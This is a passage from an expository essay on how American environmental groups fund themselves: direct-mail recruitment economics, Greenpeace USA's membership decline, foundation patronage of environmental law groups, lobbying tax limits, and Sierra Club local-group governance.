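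According to a January 1990 newspaper report, also on Muskat's page, the Sierra Club sent 20 million pieces of mail the year before, spending $5.6 million of its $35 million budget. Knudson used figures supplied by the major environmental organizations to put their combined total for 2000 at more than 160 million pieces. The 1 percent response rate comes from internal Sierra Club documents he cites, which also gave an average contribution of $18.

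Many people who join do not renew. Around 2000 the Sierra Club had to replace about 150,000 of its 600,000 members every year. Its executive director, Carl Pope, estimated that about a third of the giving public prefers to pick a new organization each year. If he was right, better letters or a better magazine would have kept only some of the members who left.

The last step is to ask the members who stay to give more. Alfred Runte, who sat on the board of the National Parks Conservation Association in the 1990s, told Knudson that board members used to say, cynically, that a dollar spent on fundraising raised only a dollar unless it happened to reach a big donor.

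### One million letters

An example shows why Runte's joke was close to the truth. Suppose a group sends a million letters at $0.40 each, which costs $400,000, and 1 percent of the recipients join. Each member pays a constant $25 a year in dues and costs $8 a year to service with magazines, renewal notices and record-keeping, which leaves $17. Half renew after the first year, and three quarters of the remaining members renew each year after that.

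| Year | Members | Dues after servicing | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $170,000 | –$230,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | $85,000 | –$145,000 |
| 3 | 3,750 | $63,750 | –$81,250 |
| 4 | 2,813 | $47,813 | –$33,438 |
| 5 | 2,109 | $35,859 | +$2,422 |

The mailing breaks even in the fifth year, when almost four fifths of the recruits have left. If the group lasts until the last recruit leaves, the average recruit will have stayed three years and contributed $51 after servicing costs, compared with the $40 spent to recruit her. That leaves the group $110,000 to spend on its cause, about 15 percent of the $750,000 the recruits paid in dues.

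Small changes in the response rate make a large difference. At 2 percent, the mailing pays for itself in the second year, but below about 0.8 percent it never does, which is why groups test first. The surplus also nearly doubles if one recruit in a hundred later gives $1,000, so groups mail a million people partly to find the hundred who will give that much.

The example assumes higher mailing costs than some groups actually had. The Sierra Club's 1989 figures work out to 28 cents a letter, and the Wilderness Society spent about 24 cents on each of the 6.2 million letters it sent in 1999. But the example's $25 dues are also higher than the $18 the Sierra Club typically received. With 28-cent letters and $18 dues, and everything else unchanged, the mailing would not break even until the tenth year.

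A group that wants to grow by mail therefore needs money before it has members. In the example, it is $230,000 short at the end of the first year, and every further mailing adds to the shortfall before it begins to help. John Gardner's wealthy friends funded Common Cause through this early period, but a small local group usually has no such backers. One experienced fundraiser wrote in Nonprofit Quarterly that mass mailings to strangers were becoming less effective at finding new donors for grassroots groups, which the writer defined as those with fewer than 2,000 active donors.

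The early losses also look bad in a charity's accounts. In the first year, the example group spends $400,000 on letters to bring in $250,000. Some real groups responded by classing much of the cost as public education. The Wilderness Society counted the lines in its membership letter, decided that 87 percent were educational, and moved $1.3 million out of its fundraising costs. Defenders of Wildlife reported spending 19 percent of its budget on fundraising and management, but Knudson calculated that the share was above 50 percent without the reclassification. Both groups said they were following the rules or really were educating people. Daniel Borochoff, who ran a charity watchdog, thought it was acceptable to class up to 30 percent as education.

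### Why membership falls when the mailing stops

The same arithmetic works for a whole organization. Let M(t) be the number of members in year t, s the share who renew, r the response rate and N the number of letters sent. Then

M(t+1) = sM(t) + rN

If all three rates stay the same, membership settles at rN/(1 – s), the level at which recruits replace the people who leave. With the Sierra Club's numbers, s is 0.75, and holding membership at 600,000 takes 150,000 recruits a year, or 15 million letters at a 1 percent response rate. The club reported 20 million pieces for 1989, which suggests that this estimate is about the right scale, though some of those pieces probably went to existing members.

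If the mailing stops, rN drops to zero and a quarter of the members leave every year. Membership would fall from 600,000 to 450,000 after one year, about 142,000 after five and 60,000 after eight. In practice the decline would slow, because recent recruits are the most likely to leave and there would soon be none. But a group that relies entirely on mail would have no new members, unlike a federation whose chapters recruit through friends.

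The model also assumes a fixed response rate, so it overestimates how many members extra mailings recruit. Groups mail their best lists first, so doubling the number of letters should less than double the number of recruits. Rival groups are also writing to the same people. By 2001 Greenpeace's finance director, Ellen McPeake, thought the market was oversaturated. Some recipients were angry enough to mail the whole appeal back in the prepaid envelope.

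### Greenpeace USA's rise and fall

Greenpeace is the standard example of what happens when a group stops mailing, though it did not start out as a mail operation. Frank Zelko's history of its early years, a chapter in Clapperton and Piper's *Environmental Activism on the Ground*, describes a small circle of activists in Vancouver who became famous through press coverage. In early 1975 the group had hundreds of volunteers but no offices or employees. That autumn, after film of its confrontation with Soviet whalers had been shown around the world, its leader, Bob Hunter, toured Canadian universities with a slide show while his wife Bobbi sold T-shirts and signed up members. After each show, at least a dozen people came forward wanting to start a local group.

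By the end of 1979 those groups belonged to a centralized international organization based in Amsterdam. Zelko thinks centralizing was the most likely way to achieve the founders' goals, because voyages to remote places needed secrecy, planning and money. Spectacular actions at sea also gave ordinary supporters very little to do. Greenpeace had therefore moved away from mass participation well before its American membership peaked. High Country News reported that by 1997 the voting members of Greenpeace USA were 172 selected staff and volunteers.

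In the passage from *Bowling Alone* that Muskat reproduces, Putnam says that very aggressive direct mail made Greenpeace the largest environmental organization in America, with more than a third of all members of national environmental groups in 1990. Its leaders then worried that printing tons of junk mail looked bad for an environmental group, so they temporarily cut back on it. Membership began to fall almost immediately, and by 1998 it was down 85 percent.

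Other counts show a smaller drop. The Spokesman-Review reported that Greenpeace USA fell from nearly 1.2 million members in 1991 to about 400,000 in 1997, a drop of two thirds. In EnviroReporter's *Greenpeace under fire for cost-cutting closures*, a spokeswoman gives 402,000 supporters in 1997, down from 1.3 million about five years earlier. Both peaks are about half The Economist's figure of 2.5 million for 1990. The organization apparently counted its members in more than one way. Daley (2001) noted in the Boston Globe that it had changed its membership criteria, which made comparisons with earlier years difficult. Putnam's 85 percent may therefore come from comparing a generous count with a stricter one.

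In the model, a group that recruits no one and has 79 percent of its members renew each year loses 85 percent of them in eight years. But Greenpeace never stopped recruiting, since it cut its mailing only temporarily and paid canvassers kept knocking on doors until 1997. If the 85 percent figure for Greenpeace is right, its members must have been renewing at a rate well below 79 percent. That is plausible, because Daley reports that many were casual environmentalists who had liked the group's flamboyant style and moved on to other interests.

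Other events also hurt membership at the time. There was a recession, Greenpeace lost thousands of members by strongly opposing the 1991 Gulf War, and Bill Clinton's election removed a Republican opponent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nation's Green Advocates See Their Groups on Critical List* found that the Wilderness Society, the National Audubon Society and the Natural Resources Defense Council were losing members too. According to The Economist, the Wilderness Society lost 26 percent of its members between 1990 and 1993, and Greenpeace USA lost 32 percent. A large gap between the two opened only later. In those first three years Greenpeace did only slightly worse than a group facing the same conditions, so it is hard to blame most of its early losses on the mail cut.

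Fred Pearce, a British environmental journalist, explained Greenpeace's worldwide troubles differently. In *Greenpeace*, Pearce (1996) argued that the organization depended on spectacular campaigns and lost income when press coverage fell. His best example is 1995, when a successful campaign against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar oil platform followed a year of crisis. But that campaign took place in the North Sea, and Greenpeace USA had only about 400,000 members two years later. Publicity abroad evidently could not make up for whatever was driving American members away. The mail cut probably made the decline worse, as the model predicts, but nobody seems to have separated its effect from those of other causes.

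### What sells

An environmental group's letters can become frightening even if nobody there wants to frighten people. A fundraiser tests several versions and sends the one that raises the most money to millions of homes. After enough rounds, the group is using the letters that best persuade a stranger to write a check within a minute or two. This tends to favor letters about a lovable victim in immediate danger, especially if they also name someone to blame.

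Defenders of Wildlife invited readers to adopt a wolf pup called Hope, born in Yellowstone. The park's head of research told Knudson that the pup had never existed and that the park numbers its wolves rather than naming them. By then the wolf population had grown from 14 to about 160. The Natural Resources Defense Council wrote in a letter that pumps at a proposed salt plant in Mexico would put newborn whales at risk. An oceanographer who had worked on the project's environmental assessment called that false. The council replied that it would not sacrifice its credibility by sending intentionally inaccurate mail. Knudson was writing a critical series and presumably chose some of the worst letters, so his examples cannot show how common such errors were.

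David McTaggart, who built Greenpeace into an international organization, thought fear was overrated. In a 1994 memo that Pearce quotes, he wrote that "dreams are better than nightmares at winning people over." He wanted at least one appealing campaign, such as saving the whales, to bring in people who might then listen to the message about nuclear power. An appeal to save whales still depends on the prospect of losing them, so fear plays some part, but his advice suggests that affection matters as much.

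A visible enemy also helps recruitment. In the early 1980s James Watt, Reagan's interior secretary, wanted more development on public lands. Bruce Hamilton, the Sierra Club's conservation director, told Knudson that sending direct mail at the time was "like highway robbery." The club could hardly process memberships fast enough. In 2001 Greenpeace USA hoped that opposition to George W. Bush would bring in members too. It had gained 50,000 members since 1999, but it could not tell Daley how many had joined after Bush took office.

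A group funded by mail therefore has the most money when the government is most hostile to it and the least when officials are willing to listen. In 1994, when Democrats held the presidency and Congress, environmental groups were laying off staff and trying to recover from what the Los Angeles Times called a "dismal performance in Washington."

Direct mail can also influence what a group works on. When Greenpeace USA closed its field offices and ended its door-to-door canvass in 1997, its board chose to concentrate on global warming and forests. The American Prospect observed that these issues better suited an upper-income direct mail audience. Staff who worked on toxics, pollution and environmental justice objected to the cuts. The board may have had other reasons, and a spokesman later said the group had become too small and local in its focus. Groups never take up some causes at all. In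 one of Knudson's articles, reprinted in part in the Congressional Record (2001), a woman who rehabilitates sea turtles says no environmental group would help when turtles were washing up dead in Texas in 1993. She said that turtles were not popular and that everybody wanted to save dolphins.

Letters written for sympathetic strangers can also reach people looking for reasons to dismiss the cause. While the Senate was preparing to debate energy policy, Senator Frank Murkowski of Alaska had Knudson's work reprinted in the record and used it to argue that environmentalists had given up science for money.

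### A business with customers

Members who contribute without meddling, in Godwin and Mitchell's phrase, take little part in a group and so have little reason to stay. In a paper that Knudson quotes, Bosso argued that joining by mail demands little of people and so produces little commitment, and that keeping such members almost requires a constant sense of crisis.

*Protest Business?*, by Jordan and Maloney, examines how two groups of this kind, Friends of the Earth and Amnesty International, find supporters and why some leave. The phrase "protest business" likens a campaign group to a company that markets a cause to customers who can take their money elsewhere. Much of what Knudson found fits this comparison. He wrote, for example, that the Sierra Club brought out new fundraising packages more often than General Motors brought out new cars.

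Direct mail also helped environmental groups pay for lobbying. By 1985 the main groups employed almost 90 full-time lobbyists in Washington, and Mitchell credits the groups' budgets mainly to members' contributions. Most of those members had probably never been to a meeting, but they paid for people who helped win and defend major laws, and it is reasonable to count that as support even though they gave it by post.

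Small donors also make a group less dependent on any one patron. Losing a large foundation grant can force layoffs within months, whereas losing one member costs the Sierra Club about $18. Donations to the club are not tax-deductible, because it is a political organization. Pope gave this as one reason the club spent 42 percent of contributions on fundraising when the Nature Conservancy spent 10 percent. In return for the expense, the club could be openly political with money that no single donor controlled.

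That independence has limits, since many small donors can leave at once, as some of Greenpeace's did over the Gulf War. A group that relies on mail to find a few large donors also depends partly on wealthy people again. Still, one foundation can probably direct a group more easily than 600,000 people can, because they would first have to agree on what they want.

### Canvassers, email and monthly payments

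Paid canvassing sends a person to the door instead of a letter. In principle this allows a conversation, and it can reach people who aren't on any mailing list. Greenpeace's canvass gave it a local presence in many places, but The American Prospect reported that the canvass barely broke even once the group began paying the minimum wage and bonuses instead of commissions. The recruits also seem not to have been especially loyal. Membership had already fallen to about 400,000 when the canvass ended. Two years later it was about 300,000, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Greenpeace Directors Call It Quits*, and ending the canvass may have contributed to that drop. Greenpeace soon put people with clipboards on busy city streets instead.

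Fisher argued that contracting out grassroots work to organizations like the People's Project was weakening progressive politics. A canvasser may represent a different cause next month, so the new member has no lasting connection even with the person who signed her up.

Email changes the arithmetic much more. "Disruptive Hybridity," an article by the political scientist David Karpf in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Hybrids, Hybridity & Hype* (2014), examines how the internet transformed American advocacy groups as organizations. MoveOn, the best-known of the new groups, counts people on its email list as members even if they have never given money. An extra email costs almost nothing, so the 0.8 percent response that the example mailing needed no longer matters, and a group can test several subject lines in a morning. The main limit is readers' patience. In the model, sending more messages raises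 N but lowers s, as people unsubscribe or stop opening them.

Because email is cheap to send, groups also have less reason to leave unlikely donors alone, and they face at least as much pressure to find an enemy and a deadline as they did with direct mail. Environmental groups still kept using direct mail, and Muskat concluded in 2018 that they did so because it brought in more new members. An editor's note to the Sierra Club's article *Let's Ban Junk Mail Already* discloses that the club relies on junk mail to find members.

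The more important change for small donations may be the monthly card payment, which online donation pages now routinely offer. A member who joined by mail could leave by ignoring the renewal notice, but a monthly donor has to cancel. If 3 percent cancel each month, about 69 percent remain after a year, compared with half in the mail example, and someone who gives $5 a month pays $60 a year, compared with the mail member's $25. A group with many monthly donors could spend much less of its income on replacing them. But some of those donors will have forgotten they are paying, and it would be hard to count on them to call Congress.

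## What foundation money pays for and what it changes

A group that recruits by mail usually spends more than it earns for the first few years, so it needs outside money to cover the losses. For *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), Jack Walker sent questionnaires to 913 national associations in 1980 and 1981 and got usable answers from 564. (He also surveyed members and donors with Frank Baumgartner. The lead author of *Replacing Members with Managers* is a different Walker.) Among citizen groups, which people could join whatever their occupation, 89 percent had received outside money to get started, compared with 34 percent of groups whose members worked in profit-making business.

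Members of a trade association often know one another already, and their employers may pay for their dues and travel, so they can meet for years without hiring anyone. The people who might join a citizen group are scattered and mostly strangers, so Walker argued that the group needs a fairly large staff just to find enough of them. Since nobody has joined yet, the money for that staff can't come from dues and must come from a patron, which may be a foundation, a government agency, another association or a rich individual.

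Citizen groups in the survey earned little from selling benefits, although Olson's theory suggests this as another possible explanation for their success. Only about 15 percent offered insurance, and on average the groups earned about 1 percent of their revenue from insurance commissions and services to individuals. The American Association of Retired Persons, by contrast, had found benefits to sell in medical insurance and discounts.

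Patrons also tended to keep giving after a group was founded. In 1980 the average citizen group got 36 percent of its revenue from dues and 43 percent from outside gifts and grants, including 17 percent from individuals and 13 percent from foundations. Business groups got 77 percent from dues and 3 percent from outside gifts and grants. Individuals were the most common source of start-up money for citizen groups, but foundations were catching up, having helped start 17 percent of the groups founded by 1945 and 39 percent of those founded later.

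The survey covers only groups that still existed in 1980. If groups without patrons were more likely to fold, as Walker believed, the 89 percent figure overstates how many founders got a patron's support. The survey also leaves out public interest law firms, which probably relied on patrons even more.

*Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, which draws on a survey of founders, rejects any strong version of Walker's argument. It finds that many public interest groups form at a patron's request, but most form because an independent founder is determined to start one. The two surveys measured different things, though, since a founder can have the idea and do all the early work and still need someone else's money. *Resources and Agendas* (2021) restates Walker's view so that a group can either start from an existing base of members or find a patron. The conservative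 federations that recruited through churches and gun clubs started from an existing base, while environmental lawyers in the late 1960s mostly found patrons.

### The Ford Foundation and the environmental lawyers

The Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund and the Center for Law and Social Policy all began between 1967 and 1971. The Ford Foundation provided most of their money, according to *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (2015), a history that draws on Ford's archives.

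Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, puts Ford's first grant to NRDC at $410,000 and its total giving to the group by 1977 at $2.6 million. Ford also gave $100,000 to the Audubon Society's Rachel Carson Fund for lawsuits over the pesticide DDT. Philanthropy Roundtable also describes a 1975 survey, which found that 86 public interest law groups had received $61 million from donors in about five years, more than half of it from Ford. The donations averaged roughly $140,000 per group per year. The groups employed 589 lawyers, about seven each.

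The lawyers wanted to sue without any urging from Ford. Some Yale law students had drafted a plan for an "Environmental Legal Defense Fund" by November 1968, borrowing from the NAACP's legal arm and the American Civil Liberties Union. Victor Yannacone, an early leader of the Environmental Defense Fund, was telling crowds to "sue the bastards." Ford had its own reasons to favor lawsuits. It had already financed civil rights litigation, and going to court looked orderly at a time of campus unrest. One Yale professor praised the students for their "devotion to action within the established institutions of our society." With a few dozen lawyers and hardly any members, the new groups soon delayed the Alaskan oil pipeline by more than three years, defeated a Disney resort in the Sierra Nevada and helped drive DDT off the American market.

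Ford's conditions mostly concerned who would be in charge. It wanted the Yale students to join New York lawyers who were fighting a power plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson, and the combined organization became the NRDC. SNAC's *Natural Resources Defense Council*, an archival history, says Ford recommended the merger, while *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* calls it forced.

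The Center for Law and Social Policy waited more than a year for its first Ford grant, until it had added establishment lawyers to its board. Ford also pressed Bruce Terris, one of the center's founders, to give up his post in the local Democratic Party or leave the center, and he left the center. Yannacone complained that the Environmental Defense Fund had pushed him out to please Ford, although he and his colleagues disagreed about much else. Notes from a meeting at Ford describe him as someone who "could not be advised, guided or controlled." Four eminent lawyers then reviewed each group's board and internal litigation committee for Ford.

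Some founders wanted to avoid this. Marian Wright Edelman advised against asking Ford for money at all, and said she had sought many funders so that no single foundation could cripple her group. The Children's Defense Fund, which grew out of that group, took money from large foundations anyway. Ralph Nader's Public Citizen paid for its lawsuits with individual donations and sales of publications.

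Ford curtailed its support for public interest law firms in 1979, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Environmental Complex*. By then NRDC, which had begun with Ford's start-up money, could find other backers. It went on to recruit a large checkbook membership, much as Walker's theory would predict, and had 50,000 members by 1985. But it still depended heavily on patrons. Bridgespan (2007) reports that foundation grants made up 40 percent of its revenue in 1987, 17 years after its founding.

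### What tax law allows

Ford was cautious largely because of taxes. In February 1969, while Congress was reviewing the rules for foundations, members grilled Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, about grants such as travel money for former aides to Senator Robert Kennedy. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House tax committee, later wrote to Bundy twice about reports that Ford planned to fund a "novel approach" to environmental law.

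The following year the Internal Revenue Service refused to grant NRDC a tax exemption for its legal work. IRS staff doubted that environmental lawsuits were charitable in the way that lawsuits on behalf of the poor were. Gerald Ford, then the House minority leader, and several of President Nixon's own appointees objected, and the agency relented that November.

Tax law has favored lawsuits and research over lobbying ever since. A charity whose donors can deduct their gifts may sue federal agencies and publish nonpartisan research without limit, but it may do only a limited amount of lobbying. A foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying faces a heavy tax. Many charities calculate their lobbying limit with a formula that Congress passed in 1976. A charity may spend 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its annual budget on lobbying and smaller percentages of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1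 million. It may use at most a quarter of that allowance to urge the public to contact legislators about a bill.

NRDC's revenue in 2005 was $80 million. A charity of that size using the formula could spend a little over 1 percent of its budget on lobbying, of which only $250,000 could go to appeals to the general public. Appeals to its own members to contact Congress count toward the larger limit, and anyone who gives more than a token sum can qualify as a member. So the formula gives a charity a reason to have members, but those members don't have to do more than donate.

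These rules allow a foundation to pay organizers to set up chapters, train leaders and hold meetings. The difficulty starts when the chapters campaign for a bill, which is often when an environmental group needs them most. A foundation's lawyers worry much less about approving money for a lawsuit or a report.

An environmental group can also set up a separate organization that may lobby without limit, though donors to it cannot deduct their gifts. Nisbet (2011), in *Clear Vision for the Next Decade of Public Debate*, estimated how much climate money was free of lobbying limits. In 2009, national environmental groups spent about $394 million on climate and energy, and their opponents spent $259 million. But only 19 percent of the environmental groups' spending, or roughly $75 million, was free of those limits, compared with about two thirds of the opponents' spending, or roughly $173 million.

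These sums are what each side could have spent on lobbying, not what it did spend. They depend on Nisbet's estimates of how much of each group's budget went to climate and energy. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, itself an environmental funder, supported the study with a $100,000 grant.

### Co-optation, channeling and selection

In 1958 the law professor Phillip Mechem warned that "the power to pay means power to control," a line the Rockefeller Archive Center quotes in its history of the Ford Foundation's grants to civil rights groups. Scholars disagree about how foundations use that power over social movements.

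In the co-optation account, funders tame groups that used to be more radical. *Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency*, a study of California foundations, describes a version in which funders capture an organization's agenda and leaders through grants, so that change stays gradual and the dominant classes stay in control. The sociologist J. Craig Jenkins argues that funders instead channel a movement toward paid staff and formal organization, perhaps without altering its goals. In the selection account, funders simply choose groups that were already moderate. Critics on the left object to selection too, and a 2010 article in CounterPunch accuses liberal foundations of backing centrist groups within a movement and shutting out the left.

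Each account makes a different prediction about what happens when the money arrives.

| Account | A funded group after its first grant | The movement as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Co-optation | Gives up aims or tactics it used to have | Becomes tamer as militant groups change |
| Channeling | Adds lawyers, managers and a formal board, and may keep its aims | Gains professional groups faster than other kinds |
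| Selection | Carries on much as before, with a bigger budget | Moderate groups outgrow the rest |

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could follow funded groups and similar unfunded ones for several years before and after the first grant. If the funded groups were already less militant and the gap stayed the same, that would favor selection. If they changed only after they got the money, funders probably contributed to the change. All three explanations could also be true of different groups in the same movement.

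Ford's dealings with the Center for Law and Social Policy show why this test is harder than it sounds. The center lost Terris and strengthened its board before Ford gave it anything. Someone comparing the center before and after the grant would see little change and conclude that Ford had chosen a group that was already respectable, missing the pressure Ford had applied beforehand. Other founders may have made similar changes before anyone asked.

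Patrons can also stop funding a group they have failed to change. Students for a Democratic Society, the 1960s student movement, had more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, but Walker reports that its main income was a series of grants from the United Auto Workers. The union stopped paying as the students grew more revolutionary, and their staff and central office collapsed almost immediately. The organization was already splitting into factions, so it might have collapsed anyway, but its members' dues could not keep it going.

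Walker's survey offers some evidence for selection. Of the groups that received government money, 46 percent wanted government to do more, compared with 21 percent of the others. He concluded that agencies rarely sponsor groups that don't share their basic sympathies. That seems likely, but a single survey cannot rule out that some groups started wanting government to do more after it funded them.

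### What the grant records show

*Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017) has the longest run of data on environmental grants. It combines records of grants from 1961 to 2000 with an inventory of the environmental organizations active in those years, to compare groups that received money with groups that didn't. Foundations favored groups with conservative, mainstream ideas about the environment, groups that avoided protest, older groups and groups in the Northeast. More than half of the grants went to the top 20 recipients.

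Selection explains this pattern well, since a funder who prefers groups that avoid protest doesn't need to talk anyone out of protesting. But a preference that lasts four decades also gives people starting new groups a good reason to set up the kind that gets grants, which would be channeling. Distinguishing selection from channeling would require knowing what those people would have done without the money.

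Nisbet (2018) describes how climate funders came to act together in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*. In 1991 three large foundations set up the Energy Foundation to make grants on their behalf, mainly for renewable energy and efficiency. Grantees could apply to one funder instead of several. Critics said that this left grantees with no other funder to turn to, and that those who questioned the foundation's goals were warned they might lose their funding. If the critics are right, this comes close to co-optation. By 2005 critics including Jenkins and the sociologist Robert Brulle were arguing that such funders had produced a movement of polite reformers who could not beat the fossil fuel industry.

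A larger group of foundations then adopted a shared plan called *Design to Win* and gave more than $368 million for work on climate change between 2008 and 2011. Nisbet found that 25 organizations received over half of the money. Nearly all were professional national groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund and NRDC, and very few grants paid for grassroots organizing.

Delfin and Tang disputed this picture in a 2007 analysis, cited by Nisbet, of grants from the Energy Foundation and other funders. They found support for local activist groups as well as centrist national ones, and thought the pattern was much more complicated than most of the literature claimed. Both findings can be true if foundations gave to many kinds of group but sent most of the money to a few. The size of its grant probably matters more to a local group than the variety of groups its funder supports.

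Nisbet also cites Tim Bartley, a sociologist who studied forest certification, in which companies can label wood from forests that meet agreed standards. In Bartley's account, foundations helped build a field by bringing together organizations that had little to do with one another around a common strategy, in addition to choosing or restraining individual groups. Militant groups could help this strategy without becoming less militant, because their protests gave retailers a reason to want the label.

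The evidence for selection is fairly strong, and Ford's conditions in 1969 and 1970 look like channeling. The evidence for co-optation is thinner and comes mostly from people who had fallen out with a funder. Channeling may matter most for membership, though, because a movement could keep all its goals and still end up with very few people who know how to run a chapter.

### What foundations can do that members can't

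Foundations can pay for work long before the public cares about it. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Rockefeller Foundation began funding climate research at the University of East Anglia in 1974, before scientists agreed on whether the climate was changing. A mass mailing that year probably would not have raised much money for research on the history of the weather. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a separate foundation, made its first climate grants in 1984 and was still making them more than 25 years later (Northrop and Bailey, *Program Review, 2005–2010*, 2010).

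Foundations can also support causes with no natural constituency. The woman who could find no environmental group to help her sea turtles had run into the limits of direct mail, but a foundation can fund turtle protection simply because it thinks turtles matter. Walker thought that without patrons very few groups would seek broad public benefits, and that most of those left would represent small, close-knit communities or depend on some part of the public staying angry.

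Foundations can also hire specialists and stick with a technical subject for years. Few volunteers would follow a utility commission's hearings for that long. The Energy Foundation takes credit for helping to pass renewable energy mandates in dozens of states, but it is not a neutral judge of its own results, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy has noted that the achievements of climate philanthropy are hard to evaluate.

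This expertise carries a risk when funders agree with one another. Nisbet told the Chronicle that many large funders see themselves as strategists as well as grant makers. If they share a strategy that is wrong, much of the movement will make the same mistake at once. After a major bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions failed in the Senate in 2010, some analysts urged foundations to fund a wider range of organizations and approaches. A membership federation can also make a bad decision, but its members can vote out the leaders responsible, which a foundation's grantees cannot do.

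### How much reaches grassroots groups

Some funders changed their priorities after 2010. Nisbet examined 2,502 grants made by 19 foundations from 2011 to 2015 and found that money had shifted toward state and city projects, low-income and minority communities, public mobilization and campaigns against the fossil fuel industry. Nearly a quarter of the money still went to renewable energy and efficiency. He chose the 19 partly because they were associated with particular approaches, so other funders may have changed less.

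Other studies suggest that grassroots groups receive little foundation money. The best known is Hansen's *Cultivating the Grassroots* (2012), written for the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP), which wants foundations to give more to disadvantaged communities. A 2020 study by the Tishman Center at The New School covered the Gulf South and the Midwest. NCRP (2023) later cited a figure from Candid, which collects data on nonprofits.

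| Source | Money covered | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins and colleagues | Foundation grants to environmental groups, 2000 | Environmental justice and other alternatives to mainstream ideas | Over 5% |
| Hansen | Environmental grants of $10,000 or more from 701 large foundations, 2007–09 | Grants meant to benefit any of 11 disadvantaged populations | 15% |
| Hansen | The same grants | Grants for "social justice" | 11% |
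| Tishman Center | Environmental grants in two regions | Grants to environmental justice organizations | 1% |
| NCRP, from Candid | Philanthropic funding to limit climate change | Justice- and equity-oriented work | 3.75% |

These figures do not show a decline, because each one measures something different. Hansen's figures classify grants by purpose and intended beneficiary, not by recipient, so they don't show the share that reached grassroots groups. A national organization's project in a poor neighborhood would count toward the 15 percent, while a grant to a local river club meant to benefit everyone would not. The data also leave out grants under $10,000, which are probably the ones a small local group is most likely to get.

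Some figures in Hansen's report seem to show the opposite. In a survey of members of the Environmental Grantmakers Association, 52 percent of environmental grant dollars and 74 percent of climate dollars in 2009 went to advocacy, organizing and public policy. But this category includes both organizers holding local meetings and lawyers drafting amendments in Washington. None of these studies measures how much money went to groups whose members meet and elect their leaders.

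Hansen argues that funders' concentration on national groups has failed, since grant makers gave $10 billion to environmental work from 2000 to 2009 without a significant policy win since the 1980s. That is too harsh, because the federal program that cut acid rain in the 1990s, which she mentions herself, was surely significant. Her argument that national groups lacked organized support does not depend on the claim that there were no significant wins. Her report asks funders to put at least a quarter of their grant dollars into grassroots advocacy, organizing and civic engagement.

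Part of the obstacle is practical. The Tishman Center found that funders and environmental justice groups both named movement-building and civic participation as priorities, but the groups relied on community organizing and direct action while funders concentrated on more traditional policy work. Hansen suggests that large foundations may also find it easier to make a few big grants. A foundation with $10 million could make two grants of $5 million or 200 grants of $50,000, but the smaller grants would require reading many more applications. She suggests paying intermediaries to distribute the money in smaller grants, which is roughly what the Energy Foundation did for national groups.

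## What chapters produce and who controls the organization

Sierra Club members elect the club's 15 volunteer directors, choosing five each spring for three-year terms, as Becktold (2017) explains in *Board of Director Election Results are In*. A committee nominates most of the candidates, but others can get onto the ballot by petition. Members also elect the executive committees of their state chapter and local group, so a member who dislikes a national decision can complain at several levels of the club and can run for office herself.

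In 1997, Greenpeace USA had 172 voting members, about one for every 2,300 supporters. In an organization with no members, such as the Children's Defense Fund, the board normally appoints its own successors. Patrons can threaten to stop paying, and a state attorney general can sue a board that misuses money, but no supporter can vote the directors out.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. When people leave, the organization loses money. Trying to change it takes them more effort, but leaders also learn what is wrong.

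A member who joined by mail and has no vote can write an angry letter, but the leaders are free to ignore it. Her only real sanction is to let her membership lapse, and the leaders learn very little from that. Suppose a group has 600,000 members and a quarter of them fail to renew in a normal year, as at the Sierra Club around 2000. If the board makes a decision that drives out another 10,000, the renewal rate falls from 75 percent to just over 73. A recession or a friendlier president could easily have the same effect. Even if the board guesses that people left in protest, it can't tell whether they thought the decision was too bold or too timid.

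The board could survey former members, and it could easily tell why people left if many quit suddenly, as they did at Greenpeace during the Gulf War. But in most cases it would be simpler to mail more recruitment letters. At $40 per recruit, as assumed in the earlier mailing example, replacing the 10,000 would cost $400,000, and the new members would know nothing about the quarrel.

Hirschman also worried that the people who care most about an organization's quality may leave first and take their complaints with them. Chapters can give those people reasons to stay, such as friends or a post in the group. That helps only if a reasonable number of members have some contact with their chapter.

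### Inside the Sierra Club's local groups

In 2003 the Sierra Club's leaders were concerned that their local groups were not living up to their potential. They opened the club's records to researchers, and the Sierra Club Foundation paid part of the cost. The resulting study, *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010), provides the most detailed evidence on what makes a local environmental group work.

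The club had about 750,000 members at the time, with 62 chapters and 343 local groups. It had to fill about 12,500 leadership posts, or one for every 60 members, and 10,000 of those posts were local. The committee members who answered the survey held more than two posts each on average, so there were probably far fewer leaders than posts.

Very few members took part in their local group. The median group had 1,091 members, and the median chair estimated that 15 people participated regularly and another 12 occasionally, together about 2.5 percent of members. The average was 37 participants per group, which would make about 12,800 across all 343 groups, or less than 2 percent of the club's members. That total is not much larger than the number of local posts, so a large share of participants probably also held one. Members' own accounts suggest wider participation. In a 1978 survey that Andrews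 and colleagues cite, 10 percent called themselves active and 15 percent had been on an outing.

The researchers interviewed the chairs of 368 groups and chapters by telephone, about 91 percent of those they approached, and collected questionnaires from 1,624 executive committee members. Their published analysis covers only the local groups, about half of which had complete enough data. It looks at three outcomes:

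- Public recognition is the chair's rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, of such things as whether officials consult the group and candidates want its endorsement. The average was 2.7.
- Member engagement is the number of people who take part, regularly or occasionally.
- Leader development is how far committee members agreed that volunteering had improved 19 of their skills, including delegating and speaking in public. The average was 3.1 out of 5, so the typical leader barely agreed.

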